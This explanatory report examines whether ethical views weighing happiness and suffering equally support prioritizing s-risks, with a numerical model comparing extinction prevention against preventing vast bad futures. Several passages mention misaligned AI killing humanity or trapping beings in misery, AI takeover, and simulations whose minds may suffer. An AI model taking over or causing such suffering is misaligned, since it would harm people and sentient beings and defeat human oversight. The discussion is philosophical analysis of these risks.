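# Whether ethical views that weigh happiness and suffering equally support prioritizing the prevention of astronomical suffering

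## Risks of astronomical suffering and the views that weigh happiness and suffering equally

A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain severe suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Researchers began to write about such risks in the 2010s, and many of their scenarios involve advanced artificial intelligence, space settlement, or both. Most people who work on preventing s-risks believe that suffering matters more than happiness. Many others, including classical utilitarians, reject that belief. Classical utilitarians count equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, and want the largest possible total of happiness minus suffering. Whether they should prioritize s-risks over other problems depends largely on how likely very bad futures are, how many people already work to prevent them, and how much further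 work would achieve.

### Scope and severity

Max Daniel gave the definition above in a talk for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The text of the talk, the Center's *S-risks* (2017), starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom compared risks by scope and severity. Scope is the number of individuals affected, from one person to everyone alive plus all future generations. Severity is how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Lifelong torture with no escape has the same scope and is arguably worse than death. Daniel thinks the same of life in a battery cage, which many people consider so bad that it would be better not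 to bring the hen into existence.

Human extinction would be extreme in both scope and severity, since it would affect every future generation and remove everything valuable from their future. Daniel ranks s-risks higher on both. They threaten sentient life throughout the universe as well as humanity's descendants, and they add great harm, whereas extinction only takes good things away. He describes s-risks as about as severe as factory farming but far larger in scope.

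David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had proposed a slightly different definition a year earlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines an s-risk as a risk of events that cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to the future suffering that people expect and could do something about. This threshold changes with expectations about the future, whereas Daniel's is fixed by Earth's past. If the future is going to be enormous, almost any widespread source of severe suffering will meet Daniel's threshold, but a source that is trivial compared with the others will not meet Althaus and Gloor's.

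### Good futures that contain an s-risk

Neither definition involves happiness, so an s-risk can come true in a future that a classical utilitarian would welcome. Daniel's example is a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the two are equally intense, subtracting the suffering leaves half a universe's worth of happiness, which is better than the zero of an empty universe. The classical utilitarian still has a reason to regret the bad quarter, because emptying it would raise the total from a half to three quarters. Someone who thinks it takes more than three units of happiness to make up for one of suffering would prefer an empty universe.

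Althaus and Gloor give a more lopsided case, in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. This is an s-risk, because the unhappy beings would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by roughly a hundred trillion to one. But there would be ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one, so if the happiness and suffering are equally intense, a classical utilitarian would say the event reduces the future's value by one ten-billionth. Althaus and Gloor say it is not an existential risk, except in the weak sense that the 10²⁵ unhappy beings could have been happy.

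Some critics take cases like these as a sign that the definition is faulty. *Review of the book* (Rozas, 2023) discusses a version that refers to total suffering, which Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering used in a 2022 book on s-risks. Under this version, a galaxy where everyone has an amazing life apart from a few minutes of very mild discomfort would be a very serious s-risk if it had enough inhabitants, because the minutes would add up to an astronomical total. Daniel's definition excludes this galaxy because it requires the suffering to be severe, but it would still include one where everyone has a wonderful life with one hour of agony. Rozas considers counting average well-being instead, or counting lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but concedes that these options also have unpalatable implications.

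For a symmetric view, the more useful category is futures worse than extinction, meaning those whose bad contents outweigh their good contents. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, calls the AI version "hyperexistential risk", an outcome worse than an AI that quickly kills everyone and fills the universe with paperclips. On classical utilitarianism, a future belongs in this category only if its suffering exceeds its happiness, which is not the case in Daniel's universe or in Althaus and Gloor's. Whether a future belongs also depends on one's ethical view in a way that whether it contains an s-risk does not, so two people can agree that Daniel's universe contains an s-risk but disagree about whether it is worse than nothing.

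Writers on the subject do not always say whether they mean the broad class of risks or the narrow one, and the choice greatly affects how likely the risks sound. *S-risks*, a profile by the high-impact careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that several definitions are in circulation. The profile considers it very likely that the future will contain at least some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has held, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely. It is a mistake to combine a high probability for the broad class with the badness of the narrow one. This mistake matters most for classical utilitarians, because on their view much of the broad class may be good on balance.

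S-risks are also less closely tied to existential risks than the title of Daniel's talk, which calls them "the worst existential risks", suggests. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) describes all four combinations. An uncontrolled AI could be both an existential risk and an s-risk. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without suffering. A thriving civilisation might depend on "suffering subroutines", parts of larger computer programs that can themselves suffer, which would be an s-risk even though the civilisation kept its potential. A utopia would be neither. Baumann adds that the meaning of "potential" depends on one's values. If only a future free of severe suffering fulfils humanity's potential, then every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. Human extinction also need not leave the universe empty. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI system that caused it might continue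 developing technology in a world that still contained animals or digital minds, so the "extinction" in "worse than extinction" is best read as shorthand for a future with nothing good or bad in it.

### Accidental, deliberate and natural s-risks

In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) sorts the scenarios by what causes the suffering. He calls an s-risk incidental, or accidental, if it is a side effect of an efficient way to reach some other goal. For example, an advanced AI might run vast numbers of simulations to predict how other agents will behave, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer. An agential, or deliberate, s-risk arises when somebody wants to do harm, such as a sadistic dictator whose technology multiplies the cruelty one person can inflict. Natural s-risks arise without any powerful agent. Hunger, disease and predation among wild animals would amount to one if such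 animals lived on very many planets. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks, because nobody has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

Factory farming arises in much the same way as an accidental s-risk, since farmers keep animals in miserable conditions because it is cheap. But Baumann does not count it as one, because by his definition an s-risk must exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Rozas finds this too restrictive and would include any scenario with substantial suffering. That would include existing animal welfare problems, and the case for working on those rests on evidence quite different from any available about the far future.

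Daniel thinks that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger, partly because agents who compete for the same resources may cause suffering even if they all dislike it. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by DiGiovanni, classifies such cases as deliberate because the agents inflict the harm intentionally, as a tactic, although none of them values it for its own sake.

Someone with a symmetric view also has to ask whether the processes in the accidental scenarios might create happiness. Althaus and Gloor admit that there could be "happy subroutines" too. They reply that the risks are more likely to outweigh the benefits for anyone who puts preventing suffering at least somewhat ahead of creating happiness, which a classical utilitarian does not. They also argue that what people value is complex, so fewer arrangements of matter would count as highly valuable than as strong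 suffering. Their example is a disembodied mind that enjoys a few seconds of intense happiness. Many people would not care about this happiness because it has no connection to an actual life, but a classical utilitarian would count it in full. This second argument therefore has more force for people who value things besides happiness, such as friendship or knowledge, than for classical utilitarians.

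### Which views are symmetric

An ethical view is symmetric if it gives a unit of good and a unit of bad the same moral weight. Classical utilitarianism is the standard example, with happiness as the good and suffering as the bad. A view that also counts knowledge or beauty as goods can be symmetric too.

All of this assumes that happiness and suffering can be measured on a common scale. Althaus and Gloor warn that an estimate of future happiness relative to future suffering means little without a specified exchange rate, and for their own discussion they treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as roughly equally good and bad. A classical utilitarian need not agree. He might think that the worst torture is a hundred times as intense as the greatest pleasure, so an hour of the torture contains a hundred times as many units. This is a belief about minds, and it doesn't change the moral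 weight of each unit. In practice, it would bring his priorities much closer to those of people who give suffering extra weight, so disagreements about intensity are hard to separate from disagreements about moral weight.

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. DiGiovanni describes a spectrum of these views. On moderate views, only a much larger good can make up for an increase in suffering. On the strongest views, no amount of good can make up for certain forms of suffering. DiGiovanni gives negative utilitarianism as an example of the strongest views.

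Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, is not symmetric, though it is easy to mistake for a view that is. Prioritarians value happiness and do not single out suffering, but they do not let equal amounts of the two cancel. Suppose that the moral value of a life at welfare level w is 1 − e^(−w/10), a curve that flattens as people become better off. A life at +10 is then worth about 0.63, and a life at −10 about −1.72. Balancing one of the bad lives takes roughly 2.7 of the good ones, whereas a classical utilitarian would need exactly one. The formula is only an illustration, and a gentler curve would give a lower figure, but any curve that bends this way gives a figure above one.

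According to the procreation asymmetry, as DiGiovanni explains it, creating someone whose life holds more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating someone whose life holds more good than suffering is at best neutral. A person can accept this and still weigh happiness and suffering equally among people who already exist, so the view can be mistaken for a symmetric one. It is asymmetric when applied to the far future, because almost everyone who will live then has yet to be created. In Daniel's universe, the three happy quarters would add nothing and the unhappy quarter would count in full, so the total would fall from plus a half to minus a quarter.

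DiGiovanni mentions a milder version of the asymmetry, which many people hold: each additional happy life adds less value than the one before, while each additional miserable life is as bad as the last. This difference may hardly matter in a small population but could matter enormously across a galaxy. An argument for s-risk work that relies on any of these positions may be a good one, but classical utilitarians have no reason to accept it.

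### Three premises, one of which can rest on facts

*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) divides the usual argument for concentrating on s-risks into the following three parts.

- Longtermism: we should focus on improving the long-term future. Baumann's grounds are that a being's interests count equally whenever it lives, and that future beings will vastly outnumber present ones. The main objection is that we may be unable to predict our effects on such a distant future, or that later decisions will undo them.
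- Suffering focus: avoiding severe suffering or other large-scale harm should take priority over other goals, such as a flourishing future.
- Worst-case focus: anyone who wants to lower the expected amount of future suffering will achieve most by working to avert the very bad outcomes.

Baumann presents the argument for focusing on worst cases by comparing three possible futures: one without severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with an astronomical amount. According to the argument, avoiding the astronomical future matters far more than improving today's conditions to perfection, even though the astronomical future is less likely. Baumann accepts this only in part. He is unsure how much of the expected suffering lies in the worst cases, and he thinks taking expected values seriously can easily turn into letting tiny probabilities dictate everything. He supports a moderate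 focus on worst cases rather than an exclusive one.

A classical utilitarian could accept the suffering focus, which Baumann notes "can be justified on normative or empirical grounds". One can believe that suffering weighs more than happiness, or that reducing suffering currently does the most good. The second belief doesn't require giving suffering extra weight. Three years earlier, in the FAQ, Baumann had presented classical utilitarianism as a view on which securing humanity's cosmic future matters even more than preventing s-risks, though he added that the choice also depends on how much happiness and suffering the future will hold.

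Two different empirical claims could lead views that weigh happiness and suffering equally to prioritize preventing astronomical suffering. The first is that a large-scale moral catastrophe is likely. Baumann argues that, if so, a much larger range of moral views will give great priority to mitigating it. The second, which doesn't require pessimism about the future, is that additional resources could prevent more suffering than they could create happiness. Baumann prefers this comparison and stresses that it differs from asking how much of each the future will contain. Even if a future held a thousand times more happiness than suffering, an extra year of work might still do more good by reducing the suffering, if nobody had yet tried the easy measures. DiGiovanni gives two possible reasons to expect this. Fewer people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities are more likely to be still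 open. And a utopia may need many conditions to hold at once, while preventing a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple goal.

The premises also stop being independent on the empirical reading. Someone who gives suffering absolute priority can decide to focus on suffering before looking for the best method, but a classical utilitarian can't, because for them whether suffering deserves priority depends on how well the best available method works. If that method is to prevent worst cases, doubts about worst-case work are also doubts about the suffering focus.

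### Badness alone does not set priorities

Daniel warned his audience against arguing that because the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, and s-risks are the worst risks, the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He did not accuse anyone of making this argument. He rejected its first premise for nearly any set of values, if "worst" refers only to scope and severity, because priorities also depend on how probable a risk is, how tractable it is (how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve) and how neglected it is (how few resources it receives now and is expected to receive later). If s-risks had probability zero, or if nobody could do anything about them, working on them would make no sense.

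The omission can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one outcome is ten times as bad as another, but a year's work would lower the probability of the worse outcome by one in a billion and that of the other by one in a million. The year's work would then do a hundred times as much good if spent on preventing the less bad outcome.

For a classical utilitarian, the other premise fails too, although Daniel did not press this point. Scope and severity describe only the harm to those who are harmed and leave out everyone else in the same future. Daniel's example of a universe that is one quarter suffering has the greatest possible scope and severity, yet a classical utilitarian would still consider it much better than extinction. On a symmetric view, s-risks as a class are therefore not the worst risks, although some s-risks are.

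### What it means to prioritise s-risks

Writers who say that s-risks deserve priority may be making any of three claims, and the evidence each one needs is very different.

The weakest claim is that the work is worth doing, in the sense that it makes the world better. Daniel argues that all plausible value systems agree that suffering is undesirable, other things being equal. Classical utilitarians accept this. The main doubt is practical, about whether a given project lowers the risk without doing comparable damage elsewhere.

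A stronger claim is that s-risk work deserves a share of the resources that people devote to the long-term future. Daniel closed his talk by predicting "a plurality of priorities", with some people working on extinction risks and others on s-risks. Baumann concludes that further work on s-risks seems valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. A symmetric view can support giving s-risks a share without ranking them above extinction overall, because it makes sense to spread people across several problems if the first few researchers on each achieve more than the thousandth.

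The most demanding claim is that s-risk work is the best use of the next researcher or the next million dollars. For this to be true, the work has to beat every alternative, including preventing extinction and making a good future better. 80,000 Hours does not go that far. It says that work on s-risks could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top-priority problems, and it recommends the work only "sometimes". Someone who agrees with 80,000 Hours today could reach the opposite conclusion about the next researcher in a few years, without changing their values, if good projects appear or other people leave the field.

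## How much a symmetric view gains by preventing extinction and by preventing astronomical suffering

If humanity's future will be good on balance, a classical utilitarian has a strong reason to prevent extinction, which would destroy that good. She also has a strong reason to prevent any possible futures that are terrible. David Althaus suggested a way to compare these reasons in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* (2018).

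### The N-ratio and the E-ratio

A person's N-ratio (N for normative) is the number of units of good she thinks it takes to outweigh one unit of bad. It is 1 for a classical utilitarian and 100 for someone who thinks reducing bad things is a hundred times as important as increasing good ones. A person's E-ratio (E for expected) is the number of units of good she expects the future to hold for each unit of bad.

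Suppose someone expects the future to hold e units of good for each unit of bad (her E-ratio), and counts a unit of bad n times as much as a unit of good (her N-ratio). The value of the future is then proportional to e − n. Althaus argues that the more her E-ratio exceeds her N-ratio, the more she should favour work that mainly prevents extinction, and the further it falls below, the more she should favour work that prevents s-risks or otherwise improves the future without making it more likely to happen. For a classical utilitarian n is 1, so survival is better than extinction whenever she expects more happiness than suffering.

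Althaus proposed a survey to estimate people's N-ratios. One question asks respondents to imagine creating a world where X people live in a utopia and 100 people suffer extremely, and to name the smallest X for which they would create it. Respondents should answer about 100 if they weigh happiness and suffering equally and think one utopian life is as good as one of the suffering lives is bad. Althaus warns that asking about "preserving" such a world would probably produce different answers from asking about "creating" it.

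The E-ratio also depends on values, because people disagree about what is good and bad. Althaus imagines a classical utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips and dislikes spam emails. If both expect the future to contain a thousand times as much pleasure as suffering, and ten times as many spam emails as paperclips, the utilitarian's E-ratio is 1,000 and the AI's is one tenth.

Althaus calls his reasoning "rather simplistic", and it leaves out tractability and neglectedness, among other things. He notes that even someone with a very high E-ratio and a low N-ratio might do more good by making the very best futures more likely than by preventing extinction. Comparing the ratios shows whether survival is good on balance, but it does not show which project to fund.

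### What extra work can change

The E-ratio concerns what the future will contain, but Baumann would rather ask what extra resources could change. He thinks that asking what the future will contain "primes us towards extinction risk reduction as a default intervention". He still considers the two ratios useful for reaching an overall conclusion.

The E-ratio alone does not determine whether preventing extinction or reducing suffering does more good. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future will hold 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. The E-ratio is then 100, and survival is worth 990 units. A grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth about 0.001 units. A grant that reduces the expected suffering by one part in a thousand is worth 0.01 units, or about ten times as much. But if the second grant reduced the suffering by only one part in a million,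 the first would be worth 99 times as much as the second.

### A model with four kinds of future

The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. The most similar published model is in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. That model sets the value of extinction at 0 and of the best feasible future at 1, and multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future if we do. It assumes that this expected value is positive, and it lacks the separate term for very bad futures that a comparison with s-risks needs.

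Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a vast good future +1, a vast bad future −1, and any other future in which humanity survives 0. These other futures are "middling". Let x be the probability of extinction, and let g and b be the probabilities of a vast good and a vast bad future, given survival. Two more quantities follow:

- E = g − b is the expected value of survival. (This is a difference. The E-ratio in the model is g/b.)
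- G = g/(1 − b) is the expected value of a surviving future that is not bad.

Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to survival gains E/100. Moving one percentage point from bad futures to the other surviving futures gains (1 + G)/100, because it replaces a loss of 1 with an average gain of G. Preventing bad futures is therefore (1 + G)/E times as valuable per percentage point. If E is positive, this ratio is at least 2, because E is at most G and G is at most 1. Even an extreme optimist with a symmetric view should therefore prefer to move a point out of bad futures, if she really has the choice.

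Often she won't have it, because there may be very few points to move. Eliminating extinction risk would gain xE, and eliminating bad futures would gain b(1 − x)(1 + G). The table compares a hopeful forecast with a mediocre one.

| | Hopeful forecast | Mediocre forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction, x | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a vast good future, given survival, g | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a vast bad future, given survival, b | 0.01 | 0.02 |
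| Value of survival, E | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Value of a surviving future that is not bad, G | 0.505 | 0.051 |
| Gain per point from preventing bad futures, relative to extinction | about 3 | about 35 |
| Total at stake in extinction | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Total at stake in bad futures | 0.0135 | 0.0189 |

On the hopeful forecast, moving a percentage point of probability out of bad futures is worth three times as much as moving one out of extinction. But bad futures have a total probability of only 0.9 per cent, so eliminating them entirely would gain about 3.6 times less than eliminating the risk of extinction. On the mediocre forecast, preventing bad futures gains more than preventing extinction, 35 times as much per point and about 6 times as much in total.

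Which row to use depends on what someone knows about the available projects. If she can estimate how many percentage points each would shift, she should use the gain per point. If she can say only that a year's work would probably remove about the same fraction of either problem, she should compare totals. Forethought prefers to compare equal fractions, and the choice affects its results too. With an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, it finds that improving the future beats increasing the chance of survival by 8 to 1 per percentage point and by 36 to 1 per equal fraction. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the same figures. MacAskill focuses on making good futures better, but he counts s-risks among the things that affect the future's quality and says they might be the top priority given some values and some views about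 tractability.

On the hopeful forecast, preventing bad futures does more good than preventing extinction only if it is more tractable. A year of work on it would have to remove more than 3.6 times as large a fraction of the risk as a year of work on preventing extinction.

The two forecasts differ mainly in the value of survival. E falls by a factor of 16 between them, while the total at stake in bad futures rises by only 40 per cent. The chance of a bad future doubles, but there are fewer good futures to replace the bad ones. On the hopeful forecast, lowering g to 0.05 without changing b would put more at stake in bad futures than in extinction. Doubling b alone would not. With g at 0.5, b would have to reach about 3.4 per cent. A classical utilitarian could therefore come to prioritise bad futures just by becoming less confident that survival leads to something wonderful. Mogensen makes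 the related point in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone who is sure that survival is good may need to know how good it is before deciding how much weight to give extinction risk. A low g also leaves more to gain from turning middling futures into good ones, which competes with preventing extinction and preventing bad futures.

In the extreme case, good and bad futures are equally likely and E is 0. A preprint, *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), argues that we may know so little about the distant future that we should give positive and negative outcomes equal probability. Preventing extinction would then have no expected long-term value, and its main remaining benefit would be saving the people the catastrophe would kill. In the model, preventing bad futures would still be worth at least 1 per unit of probability. If E were negative,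 preventing extinction would do harm.

Giving extra weight to suffering can also reverse the ranking on the hopeful forecast. If a vast bad future counts as −n, the totals for preventing extinction and preventing bad futures are equal on that forecast when n is about 4.5. Someone with an N-ratio of 5 should therefore rank preventing bad futures slightly ahead, while a classical utilitarian ranks preventing extinction well ahead. On the mediocre forecast, they agree on the ranking.

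### When extinction is not worth zero

An AI that killed everyone might then create suffering. *Non-negligible*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, counts misaligned AIs (AIs whose goals conflict with ours) "that trap countless beings in misery" among s-risks. Suppose that one extinction in fifty led to a vast bad future of this kind. Extinction would be worth −0.02 on average, so moving a point from extinction to survival would gain E + 0.02. The extra 0.02 makes hardly any difference on the hopeful forecast. On the mediocre one, it raises the gain from 0.03 to 0.05, so 40 per cent of the gain comes from preventing suffering. Making such an AI less harmful could achieve that part without preventing extinction.

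The future could also have value even if humans went extinct. Forethought thinks that if only humans died out, another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually. It also thinks there is perhaps a roughly even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. A 50 per cent chance that somebody else would do as well as we would have done would halve the value of preventing extinction. On the hopeful forecast, a symmetric view would still gain more by preventing extinction than by preventing astronomical suffering, but less than twice as much.

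### The worlds that need saving

In the model, a world saved from extinction has the same prospects as any other surviving world, which is probably too generous. Forethought gives an example with two equally likely worlds. In the well-run world, the future is worth 19 per cent of the best feasible one and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. In the badly run world, the figures are 1 per cent and 38 per cent. The average value is 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that she is in the badly run world, so the future she saves is worth only 1.9 per cent on average. Forethought concludes that, with these numbers, increasing the chance of survival is about a fifth as valuable as it first appears.

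A world rescued from a vast bad future is probably badly run too. The correction matters less in this case because it shrinks only G, and most of the gain comes from avoiding the −1. If both E and G fall to a fifth of their values on the hopeful forecast, the totals are almost equal, at 0.0098 for preventing extinction and 0.0099 for preventing bad futures. Forethought admits that the correlation could run the other way in some cases. For instance, if AI software could become far more efficient than it is today, both the risk of takeover and the value of a good future might be unusually high.

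### How much middling futures are worth

Setting middling futures at 0 makes sense if value keeps growing in proportion to the size of a civilisation, as it does for classical utilitarians. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. On a utilitarian view with no upper limit on value, they give this future an illustrative value of 0.0001, where the best feasible future is 1. The value is so low because civilisation could grow far larger. They estimate that even an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible.

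Some people find this absurd and hold that value has an upper limit, so that a small utopia can come close to the best possible future. In the same table, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on views with such a limit. If every middling future were that good, survival on the mediocre forecast would be worth 0.77 instead of 0.03, and more than twice as much would be at stake in extinction as in bad futures. This reverses the ranking without changing the probabilities or the relative values of the best and worst futures. Few middling futures would be that pleasant, but anyone who thinks a happy civilisation confined to one solar system would be nearly as good as possible has much more reason to prevent extinction.

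The table also includes a view with an upper limit on good but no matching limit on bad. On this view, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 instead of −1, so survival on the hopeful forecast would be worth about −99.5. Someone could weigh happiness and suffering equally in a small population but hold this view about vast ones, and so conclude that survival is terrible on average.

### Suffering inside good futures, and side effects

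In the model, b covers only futures worse than extinction, so it leaves out s-risks in futures that are good on balance, such as the universe that is one quarter suffering in the talk from the Center on Long-Term Risk. On the hopeful forecast, good futures are fifty times as likely as bad ones, so if the average good future held a fiftieth as much suffering as the average bad one, the two kinds would contribute equally to expected suffering. The model therefore understates what work on s-risks could achieve, but only if that work also reduces suffering in good futures.

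Projects can also affect several risks at once. Althaus expects international cooperation to reduce both extinction risk and s-risks, though he doubts that any single project would be the most cost-effective way to reduce both. But Knutsson warns in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures against one risk may increase another. In the model, a project that moved one point from extinction to survival would do no good overall on the hopeful forecast if it also moved a third of a point from other surviving futures to bad ones. On the mediocre forecast, a thirty-fifth of a point would be enough to cancel the benefit.

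### The problem of units

All these calculations put happiness and suffering on one scale. Simon Knutsson (2016) explains that this requires it to make sense to say, for example, that Ann's suffering is twice as large as the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, and then to add −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 and get +1. The figures can be approximate, but the quantities must add up across people as lengths and weights do. Knutsson reports that most economists reject this, while philosophers tend to be somewhat more optimistic. He doubts it himself, and thinks that someone who says a future contains more happiness than suffering is partly expressing a judgement that the future is good.

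If he is right, it is hard to say what a symmetric view is. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither. For example, it might be worth enduring intense cold on a mountain top to see a sublime view. Parfit thought that such comparisons could be true, though very imprecise. But if "equal" amounts of happiness and suffering are defined as amounts that make up for each other, everyone who accepts such trades has an N-ratio of 1. People who disagree about whether a future is worth having would then disagree about how much happiness and suffering it contains, so their whole dispute would be about the E-ratio.

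A single person's trade-offs between happiness and suffering may not fit one ratio either. Althaus describes Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for one flourishing hour. He concludes that we may need a separate ratio for each kind of suffering and each kind of happiness. A classical utilitarian can reply that Anna is misjudging how intense these experiences are, but showing this would require a measure of intensity that doesn't rely on such choices.

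Some views are more hopeful. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension, which would at least put them on a common scale. Plant, in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, tentatively defends treating survey answers as cardinal, so that going from 2 to 3 out of 10 is as large a change for one person as going from 5 to 6 is for another. This would help compare people's answers today, but equal steps don't show where suffering ends and happiness begins, and a survey of living people can't show how intense the experiences of future digital minds might be.

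The choice of −1 for the vast bad future assumes that a civilisation could produce as much suffering as happiness from the same resources. Carl Shulman argued for something close to this in a 2012 blog post, where he expected hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible to yield as many units per joule as hardware designed to produce as much pain as possible. Knutsson (2017) replies that nobody has said what the units are, and compares the claim to asking whether a joule produces more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride. He adds that Shulman's claim leaves out the resources needed to create the hardware, which could be fewer for pain. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* also questions the symmetry, citing some Epicurean views on which pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent, so that it makes little sense to call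 the best pleasure as intense as the worst suffering.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define value through gambles rather than units of experience. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. Similarly, a vast bad future is worth −1 in the model if a coin flip between it and a vast good future is as good as extinction. Someone who would prefer extinction to that coin flip should use a number below −1. If she would need at least an 82 per cent chance of the good future to accept the gamble, her number is about −4.5, the value at which the two totals on the hopeful forecast are equal. Such a number could reflect either the moral weight she gives to suffering or her beliefs about how intense it would be.

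## Whether humanity's survival has positive expected value

If a future with humanity is worth less on average, a classical utilitarian gains less by preventing extinction, and s-risk work can compete with extinction prevention more easily. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) argued that efforts to prevent extinction probably do make the future better on average. Anthony DiGiovanni published a long critique in 2021. A classical utilitarian has to answer his objections about what the future will contain, but she may reject his objections about what is good or bad. DiGiovanni thinks the optimistic conclusion is likely to hold for utilitarians who value a single thing, such as happiness, and who don't give suffering much more weight than happiness.

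Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that what happens over the next billions of years matters, and that we should act on the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. For much of the argument they also assume that only welfare matters, that it adds up across beings, and that creating a being with positive welfare is good. A classical utilitarian can accept all of these assumptions. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect nearly all future beings to live in futures where humans or their successors settle space, so they mostly ask whether settling space would be good on average.

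### Adding up happiness and suffering

DiGiovanni first objects to adding up happiness and suffering across people. A world of a million people with blissful lives, worth +100 each, and no suffering has a total value of 100 million. A second world has ten million people in constant misery, at −100 each, and 1.2 billion people whose lives are barely worth living, at +1 each. Its total is 200 million, so a classical utilitarian must call it better. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

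DiGiovanni finds it much more plausible that a world of great happiness and no suffering can't be worse than one with huge numbers of purely miserable lives. He defends the strongest suffering-focused views, which hold that a future with astronomically many miserable beings is not worth having, however many others flourish.

This objection is purely ethical and would apply even if everyone agreed about what the future will contain. It may give a classical utilitarian a reason to doubt her view. But if she keeps that view, the objection gives her no reason to lower her estimate of survival's expected value.

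### Animals

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that humanity spreads through space more or less as it is now, taking its farms and wildlife along. For every human, there are three or four farmed land animals, about thirteen farmed fish, and between a hundred million and ten billion insects and spiders. They think the average human life is probably good, since most people report more positive than negative emotions, and that the average life on a factory farm is probably bad. They are very unsure about wild animals but lean towards thinking their lives are bad, because most belong to small species whose members typically die young and painfully. They expect both farmed and wild animals to become rarer relative to humans.

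Whether this future is good then depends on how much each animal counts. Their model gives a positive value if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. For example, an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human would count for a millionth of a human on the first rule and a thousandth on the second. If the future held 10,000 such animals per human, together they would count for a hundredth of a human on the first rule and ten humans on the second.

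For a classical utilitarian, an insect's weight depends on how much it can feel, which is a question of fact, so she can't dismiss this as a dispute about values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that changing any of several other shaky assumptions, such as how good or bad an insect's life is, could reverse the result again. They conclude that extrapolating from the present doesn't establish whether settling space would be good.

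DiGiovanni agrees that extrapolation is a poor guide. He also finds it plausible that people will abolish or reform factory farming, but doubts that factory farming will turn out to be a unique mistake. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong. This factual objection is strong against anyone who relies on moral progress alone.

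DiGiovanni also offers a calculation about wildlife, based on a suffering-focused view. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will populate a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or run simulations on that scale, the expected addition is one more Earth's worth of wildlife. That would cancel the benefit even if surviving humans ended all wild animal suffering on Earth. On a symmetric view, the argument also requires that the animals' lives be bad on balance. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million happy planets is worth as much as one happy planet.

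The answer may be different if humanity never leaves Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most views that care about welfare would then favour survival, partly because humans have so far affected wild animals mainly by reducing their numbers. In a critique of their argument written for a red-teaming competition, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues cite an estimate that the average person prevents about 14 million insect-years of life each year. The estimate assumes that there are 10¹⁸ insects and that humans have reduced their numbers by a tenth. This counts in favour of survival if insects' lives are bad and against it if they are good. Either way, the effect is tiny compared with what could happen in a future that spans galaxies.

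### What future agents will want

The second approach starts from the abilities and goals of future agents. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect these agents to have technology powerful enough to shape the world as they like, to care about more than themselves, and to pursue things we would consider good far more often than things we would consider bad.

Competition could undermine the second premise by gradually eliminating everyone who cares about anything but their own power. Its defenders answer with an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Patient altruists would also try to survive and gather resources, because they could do more good later, so selection should favour patience rather than selfishness. DiGiovanni replies that patient agents need not be altruistic. An AI that maximises paperclips would also be patient, and a dictator who could extend his own life would have selfish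 reasons to plan far ahead. He grants that people who care about the distant future today tend to be altruistic. The disagreement is factual, and neither side has much evidence.

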